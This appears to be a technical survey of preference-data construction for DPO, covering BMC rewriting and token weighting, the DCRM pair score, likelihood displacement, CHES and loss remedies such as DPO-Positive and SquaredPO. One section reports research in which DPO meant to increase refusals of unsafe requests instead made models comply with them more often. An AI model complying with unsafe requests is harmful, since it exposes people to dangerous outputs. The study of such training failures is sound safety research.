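Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe BMC in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*. They show a language model the prompt and both answers, and ask it to improve the rejected answer with as few changes as possible, using the chosen answer as a guide. The rewritten answer then replaces the original chosen answer. If the rejected answer miscounts the restaurants in Paris and the chosen answer names all three, the rewriter can count the names and correct the number, whereas CLAIR's reviser has to find the error without that guide.

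A version of GPT-4 did the rewriting, which cost about $876 for 61,135 general requests from UltraFeedback. Jiang and colleagues also used two smaller training sets, one of science and common-sense questions and one of math problems. For these, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the correct solutions, then used those solutions as the chosen answers and the fine-tuned model's own attempts as the rejected ones. GPT-4 could reply "None" if an attempt was already good enough, which removed 31% of the question-answering pairs and 43% of the math pairs. The DPO baselines used the same filtered data.

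The rewritten math and question-answering pairs are therefore edits of the policy's own text. For the UltraFeedback pairs, other models wrote both of the original answers, so these pairs test whether similarity within a pair helps when neither answer comes from the model in training.

### Extra weight for the words that differ

The other half of BMC deals with credit assignment. A program aligns the two answers and marks the tokens that differ. DPO adds up the log-probability gains of all tokens equally, but BMC first multiplies each token's gain by a weight:

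$$\lambda_t=\begin{cases}1+\min\!\left(\dfrac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})},\ \delta\right)&\text{if the token differs}\\[2ex]1&\text{if the answers share it}\end{cases}$$

The probability comes from the current policy, and training treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Since $1/\pi_\theta$ is never below 1, a token that differs counts at least twice as much as a shared one. Jiang and colleagues set the cap $\delta$ between 2 and 3 in their main runs, so the maximum weight was between 3 and 4. The policy's confidence can therefore change the weight only within a narrow range, and much of the weighting is just this minimum doubling. Setting $\delta=1$, which gives every differing token a weight of exactly 2, worked less well on question answering than $\delta=3$ but still beat DPO.

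In the restaurant sentence, the policy gives "3" a probability of 0.3 and "2" a probability of 0.6. With $\delta=3$, their weights are 4 and 2.67. The push on the logit for "3" grows from 1 to 3.6, and the push on "2" goes from −1 to −3.5. The rest of the vocabulary now gets a push of −0.1, because the two weights are unequal and the probabilities no longer cancel. The words after the number keep a weight of 1, so they now contribute less to the update relative to the correction.

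A wrong token gets less extra weight when the model assigns it a higher probability. Jiang and colleagues chose this rule because the first token of a wrong passage usually had a low probability in their data. Later tokens had higher probabilities because they followed naturally from the first, so the rule concentrates the penalty where the mistake begins. It suits the restaurant error less well, since that mistake is a single token to which the model assigns a high probability.

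### Separating the rewriting from the weighting

Jiang and colleagues trained models with each half of BMC alone and with both. Each of the first two columns shows average accuracy over four test sets, and the others show length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Question answering | Math | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
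| DPO, original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| Weighting only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Rewriting only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 18.6 |
| Both | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 20.8 |

Rewriting helped more than weighting in every column of the results table. On AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B, rewriting alone added 4.6 points, weighting alone added 1.7, and the two together added 6.4. The combined gain is about the sum of the separate gains, so a developer could use either method without the other, although Jiang and colleagues call the two inseparable.

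The AlpacaEval gains from rewriting depend partly on the correction for length. Without that correction, Llama-3-8B's win rate was slightly lower after DPO on rewritten pairs (14.4) than after ordinary DPO (14.8). It was also lower on Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a language model compares replies (16.8 against 17.6). The model trained on rewritten pairs gave answers about a quarter shorter, probably because a light rewrite stays close to the length of the original, so training on the pairs no longer favors longer answers. This is an improvement if the original pairs favored padding, but a narrower one than it appears in the table. Mistral-7B improved on both measures, from 13.3 to 13.8 on AlpacaEval without the correction and from 13.6 to 15.9 on Arena-Hard.

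BMC also didn't outperform every other method. On Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B, DPO with both halves of BMC scored 18.1, while SimPO scored 26.6 with the original pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that divides an answer's log-probability by its length and needs no reference model.

There is less evidence that the weights fix credit assignment. Jiang and colleagues show one example, a question about sorting five numbers. DPO rewards nearly all tokens alike, while BMC gives more reward to the phrase "descending order". On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the preferred answer gained more probability than the other in 73.6% of cases after BMC and in 72.2% after DPO.

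### Similar answers or better ones

GPT-4 may have written better answers than the ones it replaced. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, and Jiang and colleagues had no control in which GPT-4 wrote fresh answers. But one of their ablations comes close to ruling this out as the only explanation. They kept the original chosen answer and replaced the rejected one with a copy of the chosen answer that GPT-4 had damaged, using the original rejected answer as a guide to what should go wrong. This made the two answers more alike without changing the chosen one. Compared with weighting alone on the original pairs, question answering rose from 62.5 to 64.6 and Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 17.7 to 18.9, but math slipped from 48.8 to 48.7. This suggests that similarity helps by itself on some tasks, and that better answers probably account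 for much of the AlpacaEval gain when GPT-4 rewrites the chosen answer.

Showing GPT-4 the chosen answer also helped. When GPT-4 improved the rejected answer without seeing the chosen one, which is roughly what CLAIR does, the AlpacaEval score was 19.8 instead of 22.4. Scores on question answering and math dropped by less than a point.

Shared text is not enough to make a pair useful. In another baseline, Jiang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model finish the beginning of the chosen answer, and used the result as the rejected answer. This did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on all three tasks. The shared beginning cancels out of the gradient, leaving two separately written endings with all the irrelevant differences of any independent pair.

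Jiang and colleagues also sorted UltraFeedback by edit distance, which runs from 0 for identical answers to 1, and split it into six equal parts. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the original and rewritten versions of each part. The scores are from length-controlled AlpacaEval.

| Part of the data | Original distance | Score | Distance after rewriting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most alike) | 0.57 | 7.68 | 0.45 | 10.82 |
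| 2 | 0.70 | 9.49 | 0.52 | 10.87 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 10.50 | 0.56 | 12.54 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 10.01 | 0.61 | 14.34 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 8.57 | 0.70 | 13.24 |
| 6 (least alike) | 0.95 | 7.91 | 0.84 | 10.59 |

Rewriting helped in every part, but edit distance doesn't explain the gains. Training on original pairs with a distance of 0.57 gave a score of 7.68, barely above the 7.5 before preference training, while training on rewritten pairs at 0.56 gave 12.54. The two sets use different prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large. Two independent answers may be alike because they are about equally good, in which case there is little to learn from comparing them. A rewritten pair differs where GPT-4 thought the answer needed fixing. The least similar pairs did badly for a different reason, possibly noise. The average gradient size under DPO rose from 3.3 in the first part to 13.0 in the last,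 and rewriting lowered the last figure to 9.7.

### A score for pairs

A useful measure of a pair therefore has to cover both how much the answers differ and how much better one of them is. Huang and Goyal combine the two in the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w,y_l)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin, the difference between the scores that the reward model ArmoRM gives the two answers. The distance is the sum of Huang and Goyal's two measures of edit size, the token-level edit distance $e_\Delta$ and the log-probability gap $p_\Delta$. The 1 prevents division by zero. The margin represents the differences worth learning, and the distance represents all the differences, so a high DCRM means a large share of the differences is worth learning.

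Suppose one pair consists of two long answers with different structures, with a reward margin of 0.04, an edit distance of 440 and a log-probability gap of 59. Another pair has two answers that follow the same outline, with a margin of only 0.02, an edit distance of 120 and a gap of 29. Their scores are

$$\frac{\sigma(0.04)-0.5}{440+59+1}\approx\frac{0.0100}{500}=0.000020,\qquad\frac{\sigma(0.02)-0.5}{120+29+1}\approx\frac{0.0050}{150}=0.000033$$

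The second pair has the higher DCRM even though its margin is half as large. These margins are realistic, since the average margins in Huang and Goyal's datasets are between about 0.01 and 0.04. At values this small, $\sigma$ is nearly linear, so DCRM is roughly a quarter of the margin divided by the distance.

The formula strongly favours very small differences. The one-word restaurant correction, with a total distance of about 1.7, would outrank both pairs even with a reward margin of only 0.0004. No reward model is that precise, so if a model's samples include near-duplicates, DCRM could pick pairs in which the preference is mostly noise.

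### Dataset types and the correlation with improvement

Huang and Goyal trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT with DPO, using 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They built three types of dataset. In same-source datasets, one model answered each prompt five times, and the answers with the highest and lowest reward formed the pair. In the other two types, two different models gave one answer each. The reward model picked the preferred answer in one type, and the stronger model's answer was always preferred in the other.

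Same-source pairs generally had the highest DCRM and led to the best scores, while pairs with a fixed winner had the lowest DCRM and mostly led to the worst scores. Paired answers from Llama-3.2 alone differed by 434 tokens on average, compared with 542 for pairs from two models. Fixing the winner did not change the texts, but it halved the average reward margin because the reward model often preferred the supposedly weaker model's answer.

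Across thirteen ways of constructing the data, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Its parts correlated a little less strongly on their own, at −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the log-probability gap and 0.43 for the reward margin. DCRM accounts for about a third of the variation in improvement, and with so few kinds of dataset, its correlation is hard to distinguish in strength from that of the log-probability gap. DCRM's correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations.

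These correlations can't show that similarity caused the improvement, because the types of dataset differ in other ways. The chosen answer in a same-source pair is the best of five rather than the better of two, so it should be of higher quality. Some same-source pairs also come from the policy itself. Either difference could raise scores even if similarity had no effect.

### Choosing the pair from a fixed pool

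Huang and Goyal's selection experiment is more convincing because it holds the pool of answers fixed. With $N$ answers to a prompt there are about $N^2$ possible pairs. Best-of-$N^2$ pairing takes the pair with the highest DCRM, while the usual method takes the one with the largest reward margin. Both need the same samples and reward scores, and calculating the distances for DCRM adds little compute. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores, with five answers from each source except where noted. The two other models were Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with Llama-3-8B replacing Gemma-2-9B when training Gemma-2B.

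| Source and selection | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.57 | 14.15 | 16.07 |
| Own answers, largest margin | 22.36 | 22.80 | 27.03 |
| Own answers, highest DCRM | 22.41 | 24.77 | 28.08 |
| Mistral-7B's answers, largest margin | 15.49 | 19.43 | 22.96 |
| Mistral-7B's answers, highest DCRM | 17.42 | 21.73 | 26.71 |
| Two other models, one answer each | 14.13 | 20.01 | 22.36 |
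| Two other models, largest margin | 16.20 | 21.72 | 24.41 |
| Two other models, highest DCRM | 16.82 | 24.53 | 26.14 |

Selecting pairs by DCRM beat selecting them by largest margin in all nine comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. Any one of these gains could be luck, but nine in the same direction probably aren't. On Arena-Hard, it won seven of the nine. The pairs it selected had smaller margins. For Llama-3.2's own answers, the average margin fell from 0.042 to 0.036, while the edit distance fell from 434 tokens to 356. A developer can therefore get part of the benefit of similarity without a reviser, by choosing pairs that are more alike even if their quality gap is slightly smaller.

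The gain was smallest for Llama-2's own answers, at 0.05 points. Huang and Goyal suspect that Llama-2's samples are so alike that the usual method already picks similar pairs. They also tested that model on benchmarks with objective answers. DCRM selection did better than largest-margin selection on grade-school math (23.35% against 21.51%) and MixEval-Hard (25.75 against 24.3), about the same on MMLU, and slightly worse on following format instructions.

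Choosing the closest pair without regard to reward worked badly. For Llama-2's own answers, it gave a score of 14.81, and using edit distance alone gave 13.97, little better than no training. Jiang and colleagues also got a poor result from the most similar sixth of UltraFeedback pairs. Dropping edit distance and keeping the other two terms raised the AlpacaEval score to 24.04 but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 16.07 to 14.61. These results suggest that the reward margin matters most and that the exact measure of distance matters less.

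Selection is limited to existing answers, and the selected pairs still differed by 197 to 458 tokens on average, so no experiment with DCRM has tested a correction of a few words. Drawing more samples might produce closer pairs, but raising $N$ from 5 to 8 for Llama-2 added only about one point.

### What the models picked up

To see what models learned from each dataset, Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between two answers and say, where it made sense, which answer was better. They did this for 200 training pairs from each dataset and then for 200 pairs of answers written before and after training. They counted a difference as desired if it concerned one of eleven relevant features, such as correctness or helpfulness, and favoured the right answer. They counted tone, humor and formatting among the irrelevant features.

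For Llama-3.2, 43% of the differences in pairs of its own answers were desired, compared with 36% in pairs with a fixed winner. After training on pairs of its own answers, 38% of the changes in the model's writing were desired, compared with 23% after training on pairs with a fixed winner. Irrelevant differences in the data thus led to irrelevant changes in the model. Selecting pairs with DCRM raised the share of desired differences in the training data by at most three points, which is close to what sampling error alone could produce with 200 pairs.

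Emojis were the clearest case. When asked who Larry Page is, the Llama-2 model trained with Gemma-2-9B as the fixed winner opened with "Great question!" and used emojis throughout its reply. Huang and Goyal classify five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most as emoji, and most of the rest produce bold text and bullet points. But at least one of those five is Llama-2's token for a line break, so the model learned Gemma's layout as well as its emojis.

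A result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* explains how a small habit can grow so much. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected answers, and the two are independent, then DPO's loss is lowest for the policy

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so an answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by about 1,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves toward it, and it reinforces an emoji that predicts the winner in the same way as a correct fact that does. When both answers come from one model, its habits appear in both the chosen and the rejected answers, and the ratio stays near 1.

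Huang and Goyal saw the same thing in math. They paired human solutions with Llama-2's own and always marked the human solution as preferred. After DPO, the model's accuracy fell from 23.88% to 18.20%. It had learned to write more digits, often in meaningless calculations. Jiang and colleagues built their math pairs in much the same way but did not see this damage, possibly because they had first fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions, so the two solutions in each pair already looked alike.

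It is unclear how much training with a fixed winner hurts Llama-3.2. In their appendix, Huang and Goyal list its low score of 10.31 under a different pair of models. For training that always prefers Gemma-2-9B's answers to Mistral-7B's, they give 17.79, which is above the starting score. If the appendix is right, training with a fixed winner helped, but less than letting the reward model choose.

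Some developers use a fixed winner successfully. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) describes a recipe that always ranks a large model's answer above that of a small model from the same family, such as Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, and notes its success in training the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. Models from one family probably write in similar styles, which would leave quality as the main difference between their answers.

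DCRM has a related weakness, because it uses a reward model, ArmoRM, to score which differences are worth learning. Any bias in ArmoRM toward a certain style therefore counts as a desired difference. The feature analysis is not an independent check on this, since Huang and Goyal took their eleven relevant features from ArmoRM's list, which includes verbosity.

Recent methods still mostly look for large gaps in quality. Melikidze and colleagues gather answers from 30 models and select pairs with a large predicted gap, without accounting for the distance between the answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, describes a method that also limits distance to some extent. The developers sample four answers, pair the best with the worst, and discard the pair if one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. They do this to keep the model from learning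 that longer answers are better, but the filter also removes some of the most distant pairs, because the edit distance between two answers is at least the difference in their lengths.

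## Small edits that make the preferred answer less likely

Training with DPO on the one-word corrections that DCRM would rank highly can make the corrected answer less probable. The margin still grows as long as the rejected answer's probability falls even more. This drop in the chosen answer's probability is called likelihood displacement, and the lost probability goes to other answers, including ones that were not part of the comparison.

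In early 2024, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Smaug* and linked it to pairs with a small edit distance. They and other groups also found that DPO tends to lower scores on math and reasoning benchmarks. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unintentional Unalignment* why math scores fall. Few answers to a math question are correct, so when the chosen answer loses probability, almost all of it goes to wrong answers.

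### The words after the edit

Suppose the prompt is "Add 3 and 4, then double the result", and the model replies with two numbers of one token each. The chosen answer is "7 14". An editor changes only the first number to make the rejected answer, "8 14". For simplicity, assume the first number can only be "7" or "8" and the second can only be "14" or "16". The model gives "7" a probability of 0.6. It gives "14" a probability of 0.9 after "7" but only 0.2 after "8", because twice 8 is 16.

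At the first position, the pair pushes the logit for "7" up by one and the logit for "8" down by one, just as in the restaurant sentence. At the second position, both answers have "14", but the numbers before it differ, so the pushes don't cancel. The model gives "14" a probability of 0.9 in the chosen answer and 0.2 in the rejected one. The chosen answer pushes the logit for "14" up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the rejected answer pushes it down by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is larger because "14" was less likely there. If the network treats the two contexts alike, so that both pushes act on the same logits, "14" gets a net push of −0.7 and "16" gets +0.7.

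Yuan and colleagues worked out the general case under the assumptions of *Smaug*. Let $s_w(v)$ and $s_l(v)$ be the probabilities of token $v$ at a copied position in the chosen and rejected answers. After one small DPO step, the log-probability of the copied token $y$ in the chosen answer changes in proportion to

$$(1-s_w(y))\,(s_l(y)-s_w(y))-\sum_{v\neq y}s_w(v)\,(s_l(v)-s_w(v))$$

This is negative if the copied token is more likely after the right word than after the wrong one, and every other token is less likely. For "14" it is 0.1 × (−0.7) − 0.1 × 0.7 = −0.14. Tokens before the edit don't change. The edited token itself gains one, minus its own probability, plus that of the token it replaces, which for "7" is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. (Yuan and colleagues print the last two terms with their signs swapped, but their conclusion still holds.)

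The chosen answer as a whole therefore becomes more likely at first. If it had six copied tokens like "14" instead of one, it would become less likely from the first step. Even with one copied token, the gain doesn't last, because the edited token's probability has less room to rise as the model learns it, while the copied token's probability keeps falling. The table shows how the probabilities of both answers change during training under the same assumptions.

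| Rise in the logit for "7" | "7" | "14" after "7" | Chosen answer, "7 14" | Rejected answer, "8 14" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00002 |

By the last row, the model answers "7 16" about 71% of the time, so it has learned the correction but lost the ability to double. DPO also keeps pushing in the same direction. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor that scales the update has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.32. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern, in which the chosen answer's probability rises slowly and then declines while the rejected answer's falls throughout.

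The example makes two assumptions that may not hold in practice. The first is that an update after "8" carries over fully to the context after "7". If nothing carried over, the probability of "14" after "7" could only rise. If a fraction $\kappa$ carries over, the initial push on "14" is $0.1-0.8\kappa$, so its probability starts to fall when $\kappa$ is above one eighth. Some carry-over is likely. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one, while unrelated answers barely changed.

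The other assumption is that the copied words fit better after the right token. This is reasonable for arithmetic but not for the restaurant sentence, where "of the 5 restaurants" is about equally likely after a 2 or a 3, so the two pushes nearly cancel. The harm in the arithmetic example also depends on the editor changing one step and leaving later steps that no longer follow from it. If the editor had carried the error through and written "8 16", both answers would push "14" up and "16" down.

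Yuan and colleagues also give a rule that covers any pair. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, one small DPO step changes the chosen answer's log-probability by approximately

$$C\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\right)$$

where $C$ is a positive number. The chosen answer loses probability when its gradient overlaps with the rejected answer's by more than its own squared length. Copied words increase this overlap.

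Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen answer became less likely, and a longer shared ending made the drop larger. But the rule didn't predict these drops, since the measured overlap stayed below the threshold. They suspect that an approximation for one small step is too loose to describe a whole training run.

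The problem also arises outside toy tasks. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) reports that DPO failed when used to train models to call software tools, on pairs that often differed only in the value of one parameter.

### DPO-Positive

The remedy in *Smaug* is a loss called DPO-Positive. In the notation used so far, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta-\lambda\max(0,\,-G(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

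When the chosen answer is at least as probable as under the reference model, $G(y_w)$ is not negative, so the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When the chosen answer is less probable than that, the upward push on it becomes $1+\lambda$ times as strong, while the push on the rejected answer keeps its usual weight. The words before the edit then gain probability too, as with APO-zero.

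Yuan and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts that each have a preferred and a rejected summary. Training with DPO made both summaries less likely, while DPO-Positive and three other losses that directly reward the preferred answer's probability made the preferred summary more likely.

The penalty is weak for edited pairs because it applies only to the answer as a whole. In the doubling example, the chosen answer starts with a probability of 0.54. Once "7" is nearly certain, "14" can drop from 0.9 to about 0.54 before the penalty applies, because the gain on the corrected word offsets the loss on the next one. Fodeh and colleagues call this preferred-token erosion. Their method, TAB-PO, adds an SFT-style term for each important token in the chosen answer to which the model assigns a low probability. On SciERC, a test of extracting records from scientific abstracts, TAB-PO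 improved the measures for labels and links by 11.59% relative to SFT and beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison.

Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) used DPO-Positive in full-scale training of their Polish language model. In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, they say they chose it after trying several alternatives, including DPO, KTO and SimPO, but they give no scores for the alternatives when explaining the choice. They set $\beta$ to 0.05 and $\lambda$ to 2.5, which makes the upward push on a chosen answer 3.5 times as strong when its probability has fallen. They also discarded pairs whose quality scores differed by less than two points out of ten, which probably removed many of the pairs that most needed the penalty.

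### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues showed later in 2024 that displacement can happen even when the two replies share no words and are each only one token long. They asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and used DPO on one prompt at a time to train it to prefer one single-word reply to another. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred reply's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

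| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" with a space before it |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |

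These results are consistent with the proof that a DPO step on single-token answers always raises the chosen token's probability, because the proof assumes that only the network's last layer changes. Razin and colleagues confirm that displacement can't occur in that setting. Ordinary training also changes the hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that the network computes from the text so far. The last layer has a vector $W_v$ for every token $v$, and the token's logit is the inner product of $W_v$ with $h$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, which changes the logit of every token whose vector has a component in that direction.

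Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, one for denial and one for emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (3, 1) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1). Moving the hidden state by that amount lowers the logit for "No" by 2 and for "Never" by 4, and raises the logit for "Yes" by 2. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but the model is now less likely to deny. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but the same thing can happen when the rejected word is a stronger version of the chosen one.

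According to their theorem for this case, the chosen token's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_{y_w},W_{y_l}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y_w,\,y_l}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

The first term is large when the two tokens have similar vectors. The second is large when other likely tokens lie in the direction of the update, as "Yes" does here. Other terms in the full theorem raise the chosen token's probability, so similarity doesn't guarantee that it will fall.

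### Edit distance and hidden states

For longer answers, the theorem also depends on the hidden states at every position. Razin and colleagues reduce this part to a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

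This score has the same form as the rule from Yuan and colleagues, but it reverses the sign and uses hidden states instead of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's likelihood. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

Razin and colleagues compared CHES with edit distance on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, another ordinary preference dataset. They ranked the pairs by each measure, took a group of 512 pairs from each of five points in each ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The order of the groups by CHES score exactly matched their order by change in the chosen answers' probability, which fell in groups with high scores and rose in groups with low ones. Edit distance didn't predict displacement, and the chosen answers gained probability in nearly all of the groups picked by edit distance.

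Part of CHES's success comes from length. Inner products between hidden states are almost always positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues note that pairs with high scores often have a longer rejected answer. Their comparison didn't include length difference as a separate measure, so it's hard to tell how much the hidden states add beyond length.

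The result is also weak evidence about one-word edits, because ordinary datasets contain few of them. Jiang and colleagues measured an average edit distance of 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1, even in the most similar sixth of UltraFeedback. Some very close pairs exist, but not all of them are useful for training. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from UltraFeedback in which both answers are "Female." DPO's gradient on such a pair is zero, so the pair can't make the preferred answer less likely.

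The derivation in *Smaug* is compatible with the theorem in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The full theorem multiplies each inner product of hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the model's prediction errors at the two positions. For "14" in the doubling example, the coefficient between the two answers is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the coefficient of the chosen answer with itself is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the hidden states are identical and have length one, the difference is 0.02 − 0.16 = −0.14, the same change as before. CHES sets all these coefficients to one, which discards the information that matters most for a nearly identical pair.

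Edited pairs are similar in wording and usually in their hidden states. If the two sums of hidden states are equal, CHES is zero, which is the highest possible score for a pair whose sums have the same norm. In a mixed dataset, edited pairs would therefore rank near the top, and most pairs above them would have a much longer rejected answer. But a score near zero doesn't distinguish "of the 5 restaurants", which is harmless to copy, from "14", which is not. A more direct check is to compare the probabilities the reference model gives the copied words after each version of the edit. A large drop after the wrong version is a warning sign.

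### A model that learned to refuse less

The most serious case Razin and colleagues report involved independent pairs. They wanted to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model answered every request twice, a judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both answers were the same type, a reward model chose between them.

The models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that might explain the change. As with "No" and "Never", the models learned to prefer one refusal to another but became more likely to comply.

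Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by adding an SFT term on the chosen answers. Training instead on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell beyond that. The low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, so discarding pairs with two answers of the same type might have worked too.

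CHES filtering is less useful for edited pairs because the two answers are so similar that it would remove most pairs. For example, a refusal with a few words corrected is still a refusal. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, as Meta did for Llama 3, keeps these pairs in the training data, but it also raises the probability of every word copied from the original answer. Running SFT on the corrected answers before DPO is a separate technique.

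### When the fall is harmless

A model can become less likely to give one exact answer without getting worse. In the last row of the single-word table, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other forms of "Yes" replaced it, so the reply means the same. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign. They think it may often be benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has worked well there despite the falling probabilities. An open question has many good answers, and a model can move from one to another.

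A fall in the preferred answer's probability can be useful when that answer is worse than what the model already writes, which is the case APO-down is meant for. In edited pairs, the reviser's correction is meant to be an improvement, so its probability should usually rise. A fall is more likely to do harm when the edit corrects a number, a name or a line of code, because few alternatives are also right. Developers can't tell from the log-probability alone whether a fall did harm, so they have to look at what the trained model writes.

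### Remedies since 2024

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs whose two answers are similar by model-dependent measures. Newer remedies either change the loss for the whole answer or give individual tokens different weights.

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's gain by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

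$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[G(y_w)-f\,G(y_l)]\big)$$

Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that DPO-Shift makes the chosen answer more likely than DPO does whenever the two answers' gradients overlap positively, though it usually shrinks the margin between the answers. In a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the overlap was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. They recommend keeping $f$ close to 1 and report that DPO-Shift can beat DPO on MT-Bench and in direct comparisons.

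A setting this mild would do little for the doubling example. With $f=0.95$, the initial push on "14" is 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.66, instead of −0.7. To keep "14" from starting to fall, $f$ would have to be below one eighth, where the loss is close to SFT. DPO-Shift helps more with the words before an edit, where 5% of the upward push remains.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, instead change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They show that minimizing DPO's loss also solves a flawed version of its original problem, one that penalizes changes only to the answers in the dataset. Under mild assumptions, the best policy for that version gives every such answer, chosen or rejected, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its starting probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, avoids this by dividing $\beta$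 by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one, so $\beta$ doubles for a chosen answer whose probability has halved.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR summaries and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model's summaries.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

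SquaredPO prevented the decline, but the model barely improved on the original, with a win rate of 51%. After one pass, SquaredPO also scored slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval (29.2 against 29.6), although Pipano and colleagues hadn't tuned its settings. Chosen answers still lost probability, but less than with DPO. Of the chosen answers that became less likely during the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three passes with DPO, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO.

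Part of this stability may come from SquaredPO stopping much earlier than DPO, because its change in $\beta$ also applies to the rejected answer. With their $\beta$ of 0.01 and an unchanged chosen answer, SquaredPO's push is practically zero once the rejected answer has fallen to 1/300 of its original probability, while DPO's is still at 97% of its initial strength. Pipano and colleagues also prove only that their condition is necessary to prevent displacement, not sufficient.

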